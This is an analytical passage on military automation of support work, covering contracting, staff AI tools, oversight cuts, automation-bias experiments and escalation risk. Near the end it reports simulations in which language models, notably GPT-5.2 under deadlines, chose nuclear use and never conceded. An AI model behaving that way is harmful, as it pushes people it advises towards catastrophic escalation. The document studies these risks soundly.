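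### Army MAX and contract awards

Automation in contracting is getting close to a step where an official does have a duty to refuse. Urbaniak (2026), in *ACC is changing how it buys AI services*, describes Army MAX, a platform the Army Contracting Command was piloting in August 2026. A unit that needs a service enters its request in a guided form. The software checks the request, flags missing documents, helps write the solicitation (the public invitation to bid) and posts it on the government's contracting website. Until now, this has taken a lot of back-and-forth between units and contracting offices.

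Most of that correspondence was probably about missing forms, and losing it won't matter. But it also let a contracting officer find out why a unit wanted forty interpreters for a country where it had no announced mission. Contracting staff often learn of an operation early, as supply planners do, but unlike the planners they can refuse to sign a contract.

A named official still signs the contract. Posting a solicitation does not commit the Army to anything, and under federal rules only a contracting officer with a written warrant can make an award. Urbaniak mentions no change to this rule. The Army plans to connect the platform to a system that generates awards automatically, and eventually to have the platform cover every step from request to award. The contracting officer would then sign a contract whose requirement, bid documents and award papers all came from linked software.

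Companies that lose a bid provide another check, and it doesn't depend on the Army's staff. If a losing company protests in time, the agency normally has to hold the award while GAO decides the case, which can take up to 100 days. The agency can override the delay if the need is urgent. Companies protest to win the contract, so they will challenge an unfair award but won't object if the mission it supports is unlawful.

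At the Defense Logistics Agency, software already compares quotes for small purchases and issues the orders under rules that officials approved beforehand. One signature on a rule can cover thousands of orders that the person who signed may never see. The bots that employees build mostly fetch and route documents, so they don't replace a signature. Goulait reports that managers also want AI agents that run in the background and flag matters for staff to review. These could strengthen a check if staff have time to follow up.

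### General AI assistants for staff work

The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, in December 2025 for office work and other tasks. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used it by September, and that about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day. Before the portal's launch, only about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same month. The officials who gave these figures must have been counting different things, because a single week can't have more users than the platform has had in total.

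Staff had also used the portal to build 100,000 agents by April. An officer who uses GenAI.mil to draft an order still sends it under their own name and so remains formally responsible for it. Agents are harder to judge, because one that only drafts a memo needs a person to send it, while one with access to a personnel system might change a record directly. Harper gives no breakdown of what the 100,000 agents can do.

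One of their uses, drafting reports to Congress, affects oversight directly. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said AI could draft such a report in five hours instead of 200. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If each took 200 hours and AI saved 195 of them, the department would save the work of about 150 full-time staff. Another official said a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. No independent reviewer has compared the quality of reports written with and without AI, and both men have reason to praise the tool.

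Congress learns what the armed forces are doing partly through reports like these. Staff who spend 200 hours on a report presumably waste many of those hours, but they also have to call other offices to ask why the figures don't match. Michael described loading "all the papers" into the tool and having it write the draft. A report written this way can be clearer and arrive sooner, but it can contain only what someone put in the papers.

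### What a signer sees in a finished draft

A lawyer who writes a review from scratch has to read the file and decide which questions matter. If the lawyer is given a finished draft instead, they start with somebody else's questions. They can still easily find mistakes on the page, such as a wrong date or a misquoted rule, especially if the draft is well organised. Omissions are much harder to find, because leaving out a clinic next to the target, for example, doesn't make any sentence in the draft wrong.

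Automating payment work can make the documents used to check a bill less independent. Before certifying a bill, finance staff normally compare three papers: the contract, the supplier's invoice and the receipt that a storekeeper wrote when the goods arrived. The comparison works because different people wrote the papers from different information. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 100 out of 10,000 bills are for goods that never came. If storekeepers check the shelves and record what they see correctly 95% of the time, about 95 of the 100 receipts will contradict the invoice. But if an agent fills in the receipt from the invoice and the storekeeper only clicks to confirm it, perhaps 20 will. For the other 80 bills, the certifying officer would see three matching papers, just as if the goods had arrived, and would have no reason to refuse payment.

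This problem arose long before AI. In 1977, GAO accepted that certifying officers could not personally check every computer-prepared payment and had to rely on the system and the people who ran it. An officer can therefore show reasonable care by showing that the system was sound. This is fair to the officer, but it leaves the real check to whoever tests the system.

Software can also give the certifying officer more to examine. It can compare an invoice with every earlier one from the same supplier, which no clerk has time to do, and find duplicate bills. The officer has both this search and a human check if a person still looks at the goods on the shelf before writing the receipt.

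Rogelberg notes that the Pentagon has never passed an audit, so human record-keeping sets a low standard. AI could greatly improve the Pentagon's books, but it could also make them neater without making them more accurate, so auditors still need to check warehouse stock in person. GAO (2026) likewise writes that AI cannot replace the first-hand evidence its own staff gather on site visits.

### Cuts to the offices that review others' work

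Some administrators review what the rest of the military does. Their offices have lost many people since early 2025 because of staffing decisions by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials, and no software took over the work.

The civilian-protection mission lost the most. The Pentagon set it up under a 2022 plan, after the mistaken strike in Afghanistan in August 2021. About 200 people worked on it, about 30 of them at a coordinating centre near the Pentagon. Before a campaign, they were supposed to map where civilians lived and update the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other places that forces may not attack. Afterwards, they were supposed to investigate reports of harm.

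Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the mission was gone. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign. Officials can't formally close the coordinating centre without Congress's approval, so it still exists, though largely in name. Wes Bryant, a former adviser there, said it had no mission, mandate or budget.

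The programme's critics thought that the laws of war and ordinary targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight would make commanders hesitate. Its former staff, who naturally think well of the work they lost, say it could have made a difference in Iran. General Dan Caine, Trump's chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave them some support when he wrote during his confirmation that commanders saw "positive impacts" from the programme. Its work included updating the no-strike list, which might have saved the school in Minab. Central Command's original team of ten could have done the 500 hours of checking for the first day's targets in little more than a working week.

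Other reviewers also lost their jobs. ProPublica reports that Hegseth, who has called military lawyers "roadblocks", fired the services' top judge advocates, and that the administration fired inspectors general. Hegseth also ordered the office that oversees weapons testing to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He said in a memo that the cuts would save $300 million a year. The office has since regained some staff.

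The office responsible for checking the Pentagon's AI is understaffed. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports GAO's finding that it had filled three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts as of February 2026. That month the department counted 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October. That is 126 for each of the three staff, though the armed services and agencies do most of the detailed checking themselves. The staff also have less access to senior leaders, because since August 2025 their parent office has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, one level below the deputy defense secretary, to whom it used to report.

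Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the GAO report, adds that the parent office is unlikely to fill the vacancies during its reorganisation. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to address the shortage.

Staff cuts and automation do more damage to review together than either does alone. Ten reviewers who each work 40 hours a week can spend an hour on each of 400 weekly cases. If software triples the caseload, they have 20 minutes per case. If the office instead loses half its reviewers, the rest have 30 minutes per case. If both happen, they have 10 minutes.

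Staff cuts and the use of AI each make the other easier to defend. A manager who has lost half a team needs AI to keep up with the work. If the team does keep up, a minister may conclude that the lost staff were never needed, but the number of finished cases doesn't show whether the reviews got worse.

### Will automation need more administrators?

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay argues that more AI, even in mundane tasks, will make armed forces "more reliant on people, not less". He draws on economics: just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter and jam, AI increases the demand for the data and judgement it depends on. People have to clean the data, negotiate access to another agency's files, repair the system and decide what to do with its answers. Computers have created work like this since the twentieth century. If Lindsay is right, automation will move clerks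 to other tasks rather than shrink the staff, and there may be more people in a position to notice trouble.

In his view, even the routine staff work that best suits AI requires constant judgement. He borrows a list of eight conditions under which machine learning works well. Paying bills meets several of them, since the inputs are clear and there are millions of past examples. Two other conditions are that nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision and that some errors are tolerable. Payments don't meet these when an officer may have to repay $300,000 because of an error.

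AI agents now carry out whole tasks, including many of the small judgements along the way, so an office may need fewer people per task than Lindsay expected in 2023. He wrote then that AI automates prediction and leaves judgement to people, which described the systems of the time fairly well.

The services' own officials still mostly agree with him. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, an adviser on Army intelligence, who said in November that automatic target recognition had taken a huge burden off analysts. He added that vendors had repeatedly overpromised automated analysis, which "doesn't exist today". Keith Hardiman of the Air Force said that AI helped with personnel and logistics management but was "not a replacement" for people. Major General Stephanie Howard, who runs the Defense Logistics Agency's new AI centre, told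 Goulait that her biggest challenge was employees' fear for their jobs, and that AI agents would free them for harder problems.

The staffing figures look much worse for his prediction. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* that the Pentagon shed about 10% of its civilian workforce in 2025. That is around 80,000 people if the total was near 800,000. GAO also found that the department had not consistently analysed how the losses affected readiness. The law bars the defense secretary from cutting civilian staff without an appropriate analysis of the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*, but this duty is evidently a weaker check than requiring somebody to sign before a payment can go out.

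But AI can hardly have caused most of those departures, because a hiring freeze began in February 2025 and GenAI.mil opened only that December. The software spread among those who remained after the others had left. The cuts show that a government can decline to provide what Lindsay says an automated force needs, but they don't refute his claim about that need. The seven empty posts in the responsible-AI office are the kind of job he said would matter more.

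A better test would follow individual workers from their old jobs to their new ones. The Pentagon can't do this because it has not fully identified its AI workforce. It planned to label those jobs in its personnel records by September 2026 but said it needed more money, and GAO still listed the task as unfinished in September 2025. Without such labels, nobody can tell whether a payments clerk whose post disappeared now supervises AI agents in another office or has left.

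## The people left to approve what machines prepare

A clerk who supervises AI agents spends much of the day approving what they have prepared, as does a contracting officer whose bid documents come from linked software. Armed forces can answer critics of automation by pointing out that these people still make the final decision. But in the model of the chain, the person who approves an order has to make up for the checks of everyone who used to handle it earlier, and that takes time.

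### Time for each decision

Suppose an armed force has to make 1,000 decisions in 24 hours:

| Reviewers | Time per decision if they work all 24 hours | Time per decision if each works eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 29 seconds |
| 20 | 29 person-minutes | 10 person-minutes |
| 2,000 | 48 person-hours | 16 person-hours |

(This is an illustration and not a record of staffing in any war, although 20 and 2,000 are also the sizes of the two targeting cells in the Maven comparison.)

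One person who studies a case for 29 minutes has time to check it against another source, but twenty people who each look at it for 86 seconds do not, even though they spend about the same total time.

Cutting a staff from 2,000 people to 20 could remove about two-thirds of the time spent on analysis, rather than 99%. If the larger staff spent only 3% of its time on analysis, as the first head of Project Maven estimated, its 48 person-hours contain about 86 minutes of it. Twenty people who leave all the collecting to software have 29 minutes. Sixty people, 3% of the original staff, would have as much time for analysis as the 2,000 did. This is the hopeful case for automation. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes it as AI leaving people more time, "in a perfect world", for choices such as whether an operation complies with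 the law of war.

Commanders don't have to use the savings this way. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems, so it sets no minimum time for reviewing those systems' recommendations.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Besides having enough time, reviewers must be willing to disagree with the machine when it is wrong and to believe it when it is right. In 2003, Patriot air-defence missiles killed three airmen from their own side in two accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) traces these deaths partly to errors in the system's automatic identification of aircraft and partly to an established practice of relying on its automated settings, which is a form of automation bias.

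The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's correct output, can be even deadlier. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat this as a case of algorithm aversion in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and acted on their own wrong judgement.

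### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues wanted to know which of these mistakes future officers are more likely to make. In May 2025 they surveyed cadets in a compulsory international relations course at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university.

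Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by looking at its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed tasks, five easier and five harder, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Once they had answered, they usually received advice from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer. In some rounds they got no advice and could not change their answer.

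The main results concern AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see everything they needed to check it. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public did so almost equally often for both.

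These percentages appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The 236 cadets did 1,180 easier tasks and got AI advice on about 44% of them, or roughly 520, which is close to the study's count of 516. Only about half of those can have involved wrong advice. When Kahn and colleagues looked at the wrong-advice trials alone, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in it, they estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Both rates are about double the original ones, mainly because they exclude the trials with good advice. They are a better guide to how often a reviewer would give in to a wrong recommendation, but they still don't count people who had already picked the same wrong answer as the AI and saw no reason to change it.

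The 45% for rejecting correct advice is harder to interpret. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials, then 229 rejections would mean cadets turned down good advice nearly nine times out of ten. The count much more likely includes every cadet who had already given the right answer and kept it. The researchers concede that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from cadets' confidence in their own first answers. The evidence is therefore weak for their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias.

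The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is better supported, but its cause is unclear. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while cadets got 77%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the difference in following wrong advice remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill at the task probably doesn't explain all of it.

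The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little, because recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has not changed much. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater experience with AI is due to the later date. The cadets may have been careful because West Point taught them to be, because it admitted people who already were, or because they took the survey three years later. Testing civilian students in 2025 would have helped to separate these explanations.

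The test was easier than an approver's job in two ways. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an approver usually sees the recommendation first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, while a system that an army has put into service should be right far more often.

### Errors that nobody flags

Researchers divide the mistakes people make with automation into two types, as Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* A person makes an error of commission by following a bad recommendation, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The West Point experiment could measure only errors of commission. In every round, participants saw an aircraft and had to answer a question about it, and they could not revise their answer when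 no advice came, so they had no chance to overlook a problem because the system had not mentioned it.

This limit matters most for support work, where software often sorts through thousands of cases and passes a few to a person. For example, a sensor model may raise no alarm for a truck that is about to fail, or a payment system may accept a bill for goods that never came. The staff who expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence in Minab were likewise relying on the absence of a warning.

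Suppose a program goes through 10,000 supply records and flags 200 for a clerk. A hundred of the 10,000 contain serious errors, and the program flags 80 of them. A clerk who catches all 80 would get a perfect score on a test like West Point's, but 20 errors would still get through because the clerk never sees them. If the clerk also checked 200 unflagged records at random, doubling the work, the chance of finding even one of the 20 that day would be about one in three. Over a five-day week, the clerk would find about two. These checks would leave most of the missed errors in place, but after a month or so they would show that the program is missing some.

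### Experiments with soldiers and the public

The 702 members of the public in the West Point study came from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, so the two studies are not independent. In that survey, which used the same aircraft task, people with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

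If they are right, the Pentagon may have made many of its staff more likely to defer to AI by giving over a million of them access to chatbots within a year. But the differences are only a few percentage points, and changing an answer isn't a mistake when the advice is correct. Experience with AI also meant something different in 2022, when the survey asked about things like translation apps and film recommendations.

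Soldiers deciding on air strikes have shown more distrust of AI than trust in it. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

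This is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests, but it doesn't show that they catch errors. People who are equally suspicious of every AI recommendation will delay sound strikes as well as bad ones. If more detail makes them approve more strikes, that is an improvement only when the detail is correct. The approver's character also seems to matter. According to a commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) who had read the paper, participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

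The Israeli results are hard to reconcile with officers' accounts of approving Lavender's names in about 20 seconds each. One possible reason is that people taking a survey have no backlog and no commander waiting for an answer. Another is that the early reports were "likely incorrect", as Kahn and colleagues believe. They think Lavender's use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision before any name reached a reviewer. Similarly, whoever sets the sensitivity of a maintenance model decides which trucks it flags for a mechanic.

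In a simpler test in 2024, Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films through the sight of a remote-controlled gun and asked them to decide whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some films carried correct or incorrect labels made to look like an AI system's. The trainees seem to have largely ignored the labels, which made no statistically significant difference to whether they decided correctly. But the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and 81 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

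The trainees could also see for themselves whether the person was holding a rifle or a camera. Someone who approves an invoice can't see the warehouse shelves, and someone who approves a target file usually can't see the building except in pictures the system supplies. People may resist a machine when its output contradicts what they can see, but they have no reason to when they can't see what the output describes.

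Senior officers also seem to trust AI more in support roles. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in AI across a series of imagined wars. On a scale from 0 to 1, their trust averaged 0.68 when AI collected intelligence, significantly higher than when it carried out strikes. Trust also averaged 0.68 when people kept some control, compared with 0.59 when the AI was fully autonomous. The experiment measured officers' trust in AI, not how well they checked its work. Still, if officers are least wary of AI in intelligence and supply, they may check it least carefully in the work where errors are hardest to see.

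### Why accurate software makes reviewers less watchful

The West Point survey took about 12 minutes, but an approver in a supply office may see hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one, and each correct one makes checking seem less worthwhile. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors are especially likely to miss things that rarely occur. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which employers have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI gets more accurate.

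Less watchful reviewers can still be part of a safer system. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations a day, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones. Forty get through. Better software makes only ten mistakes, and the reviewer, who now expects none, catches 30% of them. Only seven get through, which is a great improvement even though the reviewer has become half as good. (The rates are illustrations.)

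The improvement is easy to lose in a war. If the enemy starts using decoys, or the fighting moves somewhere the software has no data on, the software may again make 100 mistakes a day. A reviewer who still catches only 30% of them would let 70 through, compared with 40 before the army bought the better software. A larger volume of work can also outweigh the gain. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency whose screening becomes twice as accurate while AI triples the number of applications. The agency then approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

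Tiredness has similar effects. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when AI agents produce more work than people can review. Repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the skills they need to disagree. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

Support staff also find out about their mistakes late. A bad forecast may show up as a shortage six months later, after several people and programs have changed the plan, so the person who approved it learns nothing. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) notes that research on how people work with AI has paid comparatively little attention to decisions that involve several AI agents and delayed results.

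### Doubts, dissent and discarded evidence

The staff who used to spend most of their time collecting data also looked at it. By the time a file reached the commander, several people had seen raw images or read intercepts, and the commander could ask them what they thought. When software delivers a finished recommendation, the approver may have nobody to ask who has examined the evidence.

Doubts are the easiest thing to lose in a summary. Suppose one analyst is 90% sure that the trucks in a yard belong to the army, another is 80% sure that they unload at a certain building, and a third is 80% sure that nobody lives upstairs. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 58%. But the summary may describe the building as a military depot and cite three pieces of supporting intelligence, without mentioning the doubts. If people had handled each step, the third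 analyst might have shown doubt by looking unhappy in the meeting or asking for another day.

Dissent can disappear when software takes over a step that a person used to perform. When the Israeli lieutenant withheld his confirmation in 2003, his superiors had to notice because a step was missing. If software had supplied the confirmation, he might never have seen the order, and his superiors would not have known of any objection.

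Analysts also discard far more evidence than they keep. If a file contains three photographs of soldiers at a building, the approver can't tell from the file whether the system rejected forty others that showed children there. A human analyst who rejected those forty would probably remember them, and the approver could ask. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier on Security who says he once worked in an intelligence chain staffed entirely by people, recalls that enough information used to leak through for an analyst to become cautious. He thinks analysts can no longer tell whether they are seeing everything, though this is only one man's recollection.

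People don't reliably pass on doubts either. Junior staff hide their worries from impatient commanders, and each office that summarises a report may make it sound more certain. The analyst who noticed the school in Minab wrote this down, but the note never reached those who approved the strike. Software could do better, partly because it has no career at stake. It could show the 58%, keep all forty rejected photographs and list the strongest evidence against its own recommendation. But somebody has to ask for these features, and the approver needs time to look at what they produce.

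An approver cannot tell from a single file, even a perfect one, whether there are too many files. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to attack everything. He contrasts a human team that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day, or over 18,000 a year. A reviewer who checks only whether each target is lawful could be right every time and still approve 180 times as much destruction. Shereshevsky says this part of the argument is theoretical, and nobody knows whether armies without such systems would show more restraint in a bitter war.

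### Making approval a real check

Approvers can do better if they form their own view first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends making reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's, and asking them to explain their reasons whether they agree or disagree. It also suggests auditing a sample of the cases where they agreed. Participants in both aircraft experiments recorded their own judgement first, so the results may be better than an army would get from people who see the recommendation straight away.

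*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, which would also maintain their skills. It also proposes barring people from reviewing work whose approval benefits them, and removing targets for how many cases reviewers finish. A supervisor could track whether reviewers disagree less often as a shift goes on. To preserve doubts about the system itself, units could appoint a responsible-AI officer to record its flaws and users' mistakes in writing, as CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* recommends.

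Most of these measures need few resources, but independent judgement takes time. If judging a case from scratch takes two hours, 20 people working eight-hour shifts can judge only 80 of the day's 1,000 cases. Their commander can slow the operation down, find more reviewers or approve most cases on the software's recommendation alone.

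## Effects on escalation between states

A commander with too few reviewers can sometimes slow an operation. Slowing down is harder in a crisis with another state, because the rival may also be preparing to fight. Escalation is an increase in the intensity, scope or stakes of a conflict, whether intended or not. Automated support could make escalation more likely by leaving leaders less time to think and making force easier to use, but it could also reduce the risk by giving them better information and less reason to fear waiting.

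In the table, "observed" means something happened in a real crisis or war, "experimental" means researchers tested it on people or AI models, and "argued" means it rests on reasoning alone.

| Route | Likely effect on escalation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Less time for second thoughts | Raises | Observed in 1914, but disputed; experimental with AI models |
| Faster, longer-lasting strikes | Raises | Pace observed in Iran; effect on escalation argued |
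| Fewer of one's own people at risk | Raises, by making force easier to choose | Experimental |
| Fewer of one's own people at risk | Lowers, by making retaliation milder | Experimental; a few cases observed |
| Preparations that rivals find harder to read | Raises | Secrecy observed in 1914; effect of automation argued |
| Better information | Lowers | Argued |
| Fewer accidents | Lowers | Human accidents observed; improvement argued |
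| Supply lines that can survive an attack | Lowers | Argued |

The observed cases either predate automated support or had many other causes, so they are only indirect evidence of what it would do.

### Railway timetables in 1914

To mobilise in 1914, a European army had to call up its reservists and carry them to the border on thousands of trains, which military planners had scheduled years ahead. Germany expected to fight both France and Russia, so it planned to defeat France while Russia, which mobilised more slowly, was still assembling its army. This plan could fail if Russia began mobilising first.

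The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that railway timetables had "imposed" the First World War on Europe's statesmen. In this view, each government that mobilized by rail forced its rivals to do the same, until none could stop. Ham, in *War by train timetable*, notes that trains already on their way would have been difficult but not technically impossible to stop.

The American historian Marc Trachtenberg replies in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) that the leaders understood the risks. Russia's ministers decided on 24 and 25 July to begin preparing for mobilisation. They tried to keep this secret, and would have had no reason to if they had thought it harmless. The Germans found out. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, warned that the military situation was becoming less favourable every day.

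For a short time, the preparations helped diplomacy. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had thought Russia was bluffing. When he learned on 29 July that it had mobilised against Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, he changed course and, at 3 a.m. the next day, demanded that the Austrians accept a negotiated settlement. But Russia ordered general mobilisation later that day. By the time the British foreign secretary was ready to make his best offer, on 31 July, Berlin had heard the news and the talks were effectively over. Trachtenberg thinks it "largely correct" that mobilisation cut short a political process that could have led to agreement. He adds that governments had only become serious about a settlement because war was close.

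Others think the order of the mobilisations hardly mattered. In the same forum, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to any likely settlement. If he is right, the mobilisation timetables affected little more than when the war began.

Trachtenberg's account is the most useful for thinking about automation. Leaders chose to mobilize and knew it was dangerous, but each step made waiting riskier for the other side. When Bethmann changed his mind, he had about a day left to act.

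### Stopping and changing the orders

Russia almost ordered general mobilisation a day earlier than it did. On 29 July General Sergei Dobrorolsky, who ran the army's mobilisation section, had to collect three ministers' signatures and then take the order to the central telegraph office in St Petersburg. While the clerks were preparing to send it, the Tsar changed his mind and had it stopped. He gave in to his generals and foreign minister the next afternoon.

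None of the clerks refused to send the order, but the Tsar could reconsider because sending it took hours. Something similar had happened in 1912, when he ordered a mobilisation without consulting his Council of Ministers. The ministers were furious and demanded that he cancel it, according to an account quoted in the Samizdata blog post *The First World War almost starts 2 years early* (2012).

Software could send or recall a mobilisation order in seconds. Faster recall would be a real improvement on having to stop troop trains already on their way, but leaders would no longer get a few hours to reconsider while the paperwork went through. Somebody would have to build that delay into the system deliberately, and generals would probably object.

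Automation could also give leaders choices they did not have in 1914. On 1 August, a report from London led the Kaiser to believe that France might stay out of the war, and he asked Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke said it was impossible. The military historian Tsouras recounts that Staab, the head of the army's railway department, learned of this only after the war and was outraged. In 1925 Staab published a book showing how he could have moved four armies, about a million men, to the east in ten days.

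Staab was defending his department's reputation, and nobody ever tested his plan. But in 1913 the general staff had stopped updating its separate plan for a war in the east, presumably because keeping two sets of timetables was so much work. A scheduling program could have kept both up to date, and Moltke could have answered the Kaiser within minutes.

### How long a rival can wait

Faster mobilisation can leave less time for talks. Suppose state A needs *a* days to prepare for war. Its rival, B, needs *b* days and notices A's preparations *d* days after they start. To be ready no later than A, B can wait at most another *a* − *b* − *d* days before it starts preparing.

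| | A needs | B needs | B notices after | B can wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mobilise by hand | 10 days | 4 days | 1 day | 5 days |
| Both automate and halve their times | 5 days | 2 days | 1 day | 2 days |
| Only A automates | 5 days | 4 days | 1 day | 0 days |
| Only B automates | 10 days | 2 days | 1 day | 7 days |
| Both automate, and A is harder to read | 5 days | 2 days | 3 days | 0 days |

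(The numbers are illustrations.)

Automation doesn't always shorten a crisis, because a state that can get ready in two days can let diplomats talk for longer than one that needs four. But the same system also lets the state move first, and its rival can't know whether it plans to wait or move first.

The sum also assumes that B needs only to be ready when A is. Germany in 1914 needed to be weeks ahead of Russia, so it felt pressure almost as soon as Russia began to prepare. Van Evera (1984) argues that Europeans increasingly believed attackers would have the advantage and wars would be short, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence stronger. Governments that hold such beliefs will hurry whatever software they use.

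The most dangerous design would start a country's preparations automatically whenever it detected a rival's. If both countries had such a system, a false alarm in one could set off the other. Each government would then see the other making real preparations, though neither leader had decided to start them. A safer design would automate the planning but require a person to order any step that a rival could interpret as a decision to fight, such as calling up reservists or moving units to the border.

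Automation might also make preparations for an attack harder to recognise. Suppose a country has a 1% chance of being attacked by a rival in any week. Its analysts see the rival's trucks loading ammunition in 90% of the weeks before an attack but in only 5% of ordinary weeks. Seeing trucks loading then raises the estimated chance of attack to about 15%. If the rival introduces software that constantly moves its stocks, trucks might load in half of ordinary weeks. The same sight would raise the estimate only to just under 2%.

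Fewer visible signs of military preparation would mean fewer false alarms, but also less warning of a real attack. A nervous government might respond by keeping its forces on constant alert, though nobody has shown that this is happening. Some signs are hard for software to disguise, such as the blood supplies that Russia moved towards the Ukrainian border in 2022.

### Deadlines in simulated crises

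Recent experiments with language models also suggest that time pressure is dangerous, but they test models as leaders or advisers to leaders, not in support work. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play opposing national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, 12 of them with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was mostly passive without a deadline, but with one it used at least tactical nuclear weapons in every game. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something.

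Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change. The other two models' behavior changed much less under deadlines, and developers have since released newer models.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 76 escalation scenarios. Each model recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its answers. When the researchers asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. A government that relied on such advice in a crisis could get a different recommendation by asking again. But these results are little evidence of how a program that schedules fuel deliveries would behave.

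### The pace and outcome of the Iran war

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 is better evidence of how faster support work affects a real war. Klare reports that after a strike, Maven could review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Officials valued this speed because it gave Iran less time to rebuild. The speed also removed a pause between rounds of strikes in which the two governments might have reconsidered.

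The pace fell after the first day. Some 13,000 targets in 38 days works out to about 325 a day after the first, or a third of the opening rate. It isn't clear what slowed the campaign. Aircraft, crews and munitions may all have been limits. Staff work may have been another, because planners had spent years preparing the opening targets but had to find many of the later ones during the war.

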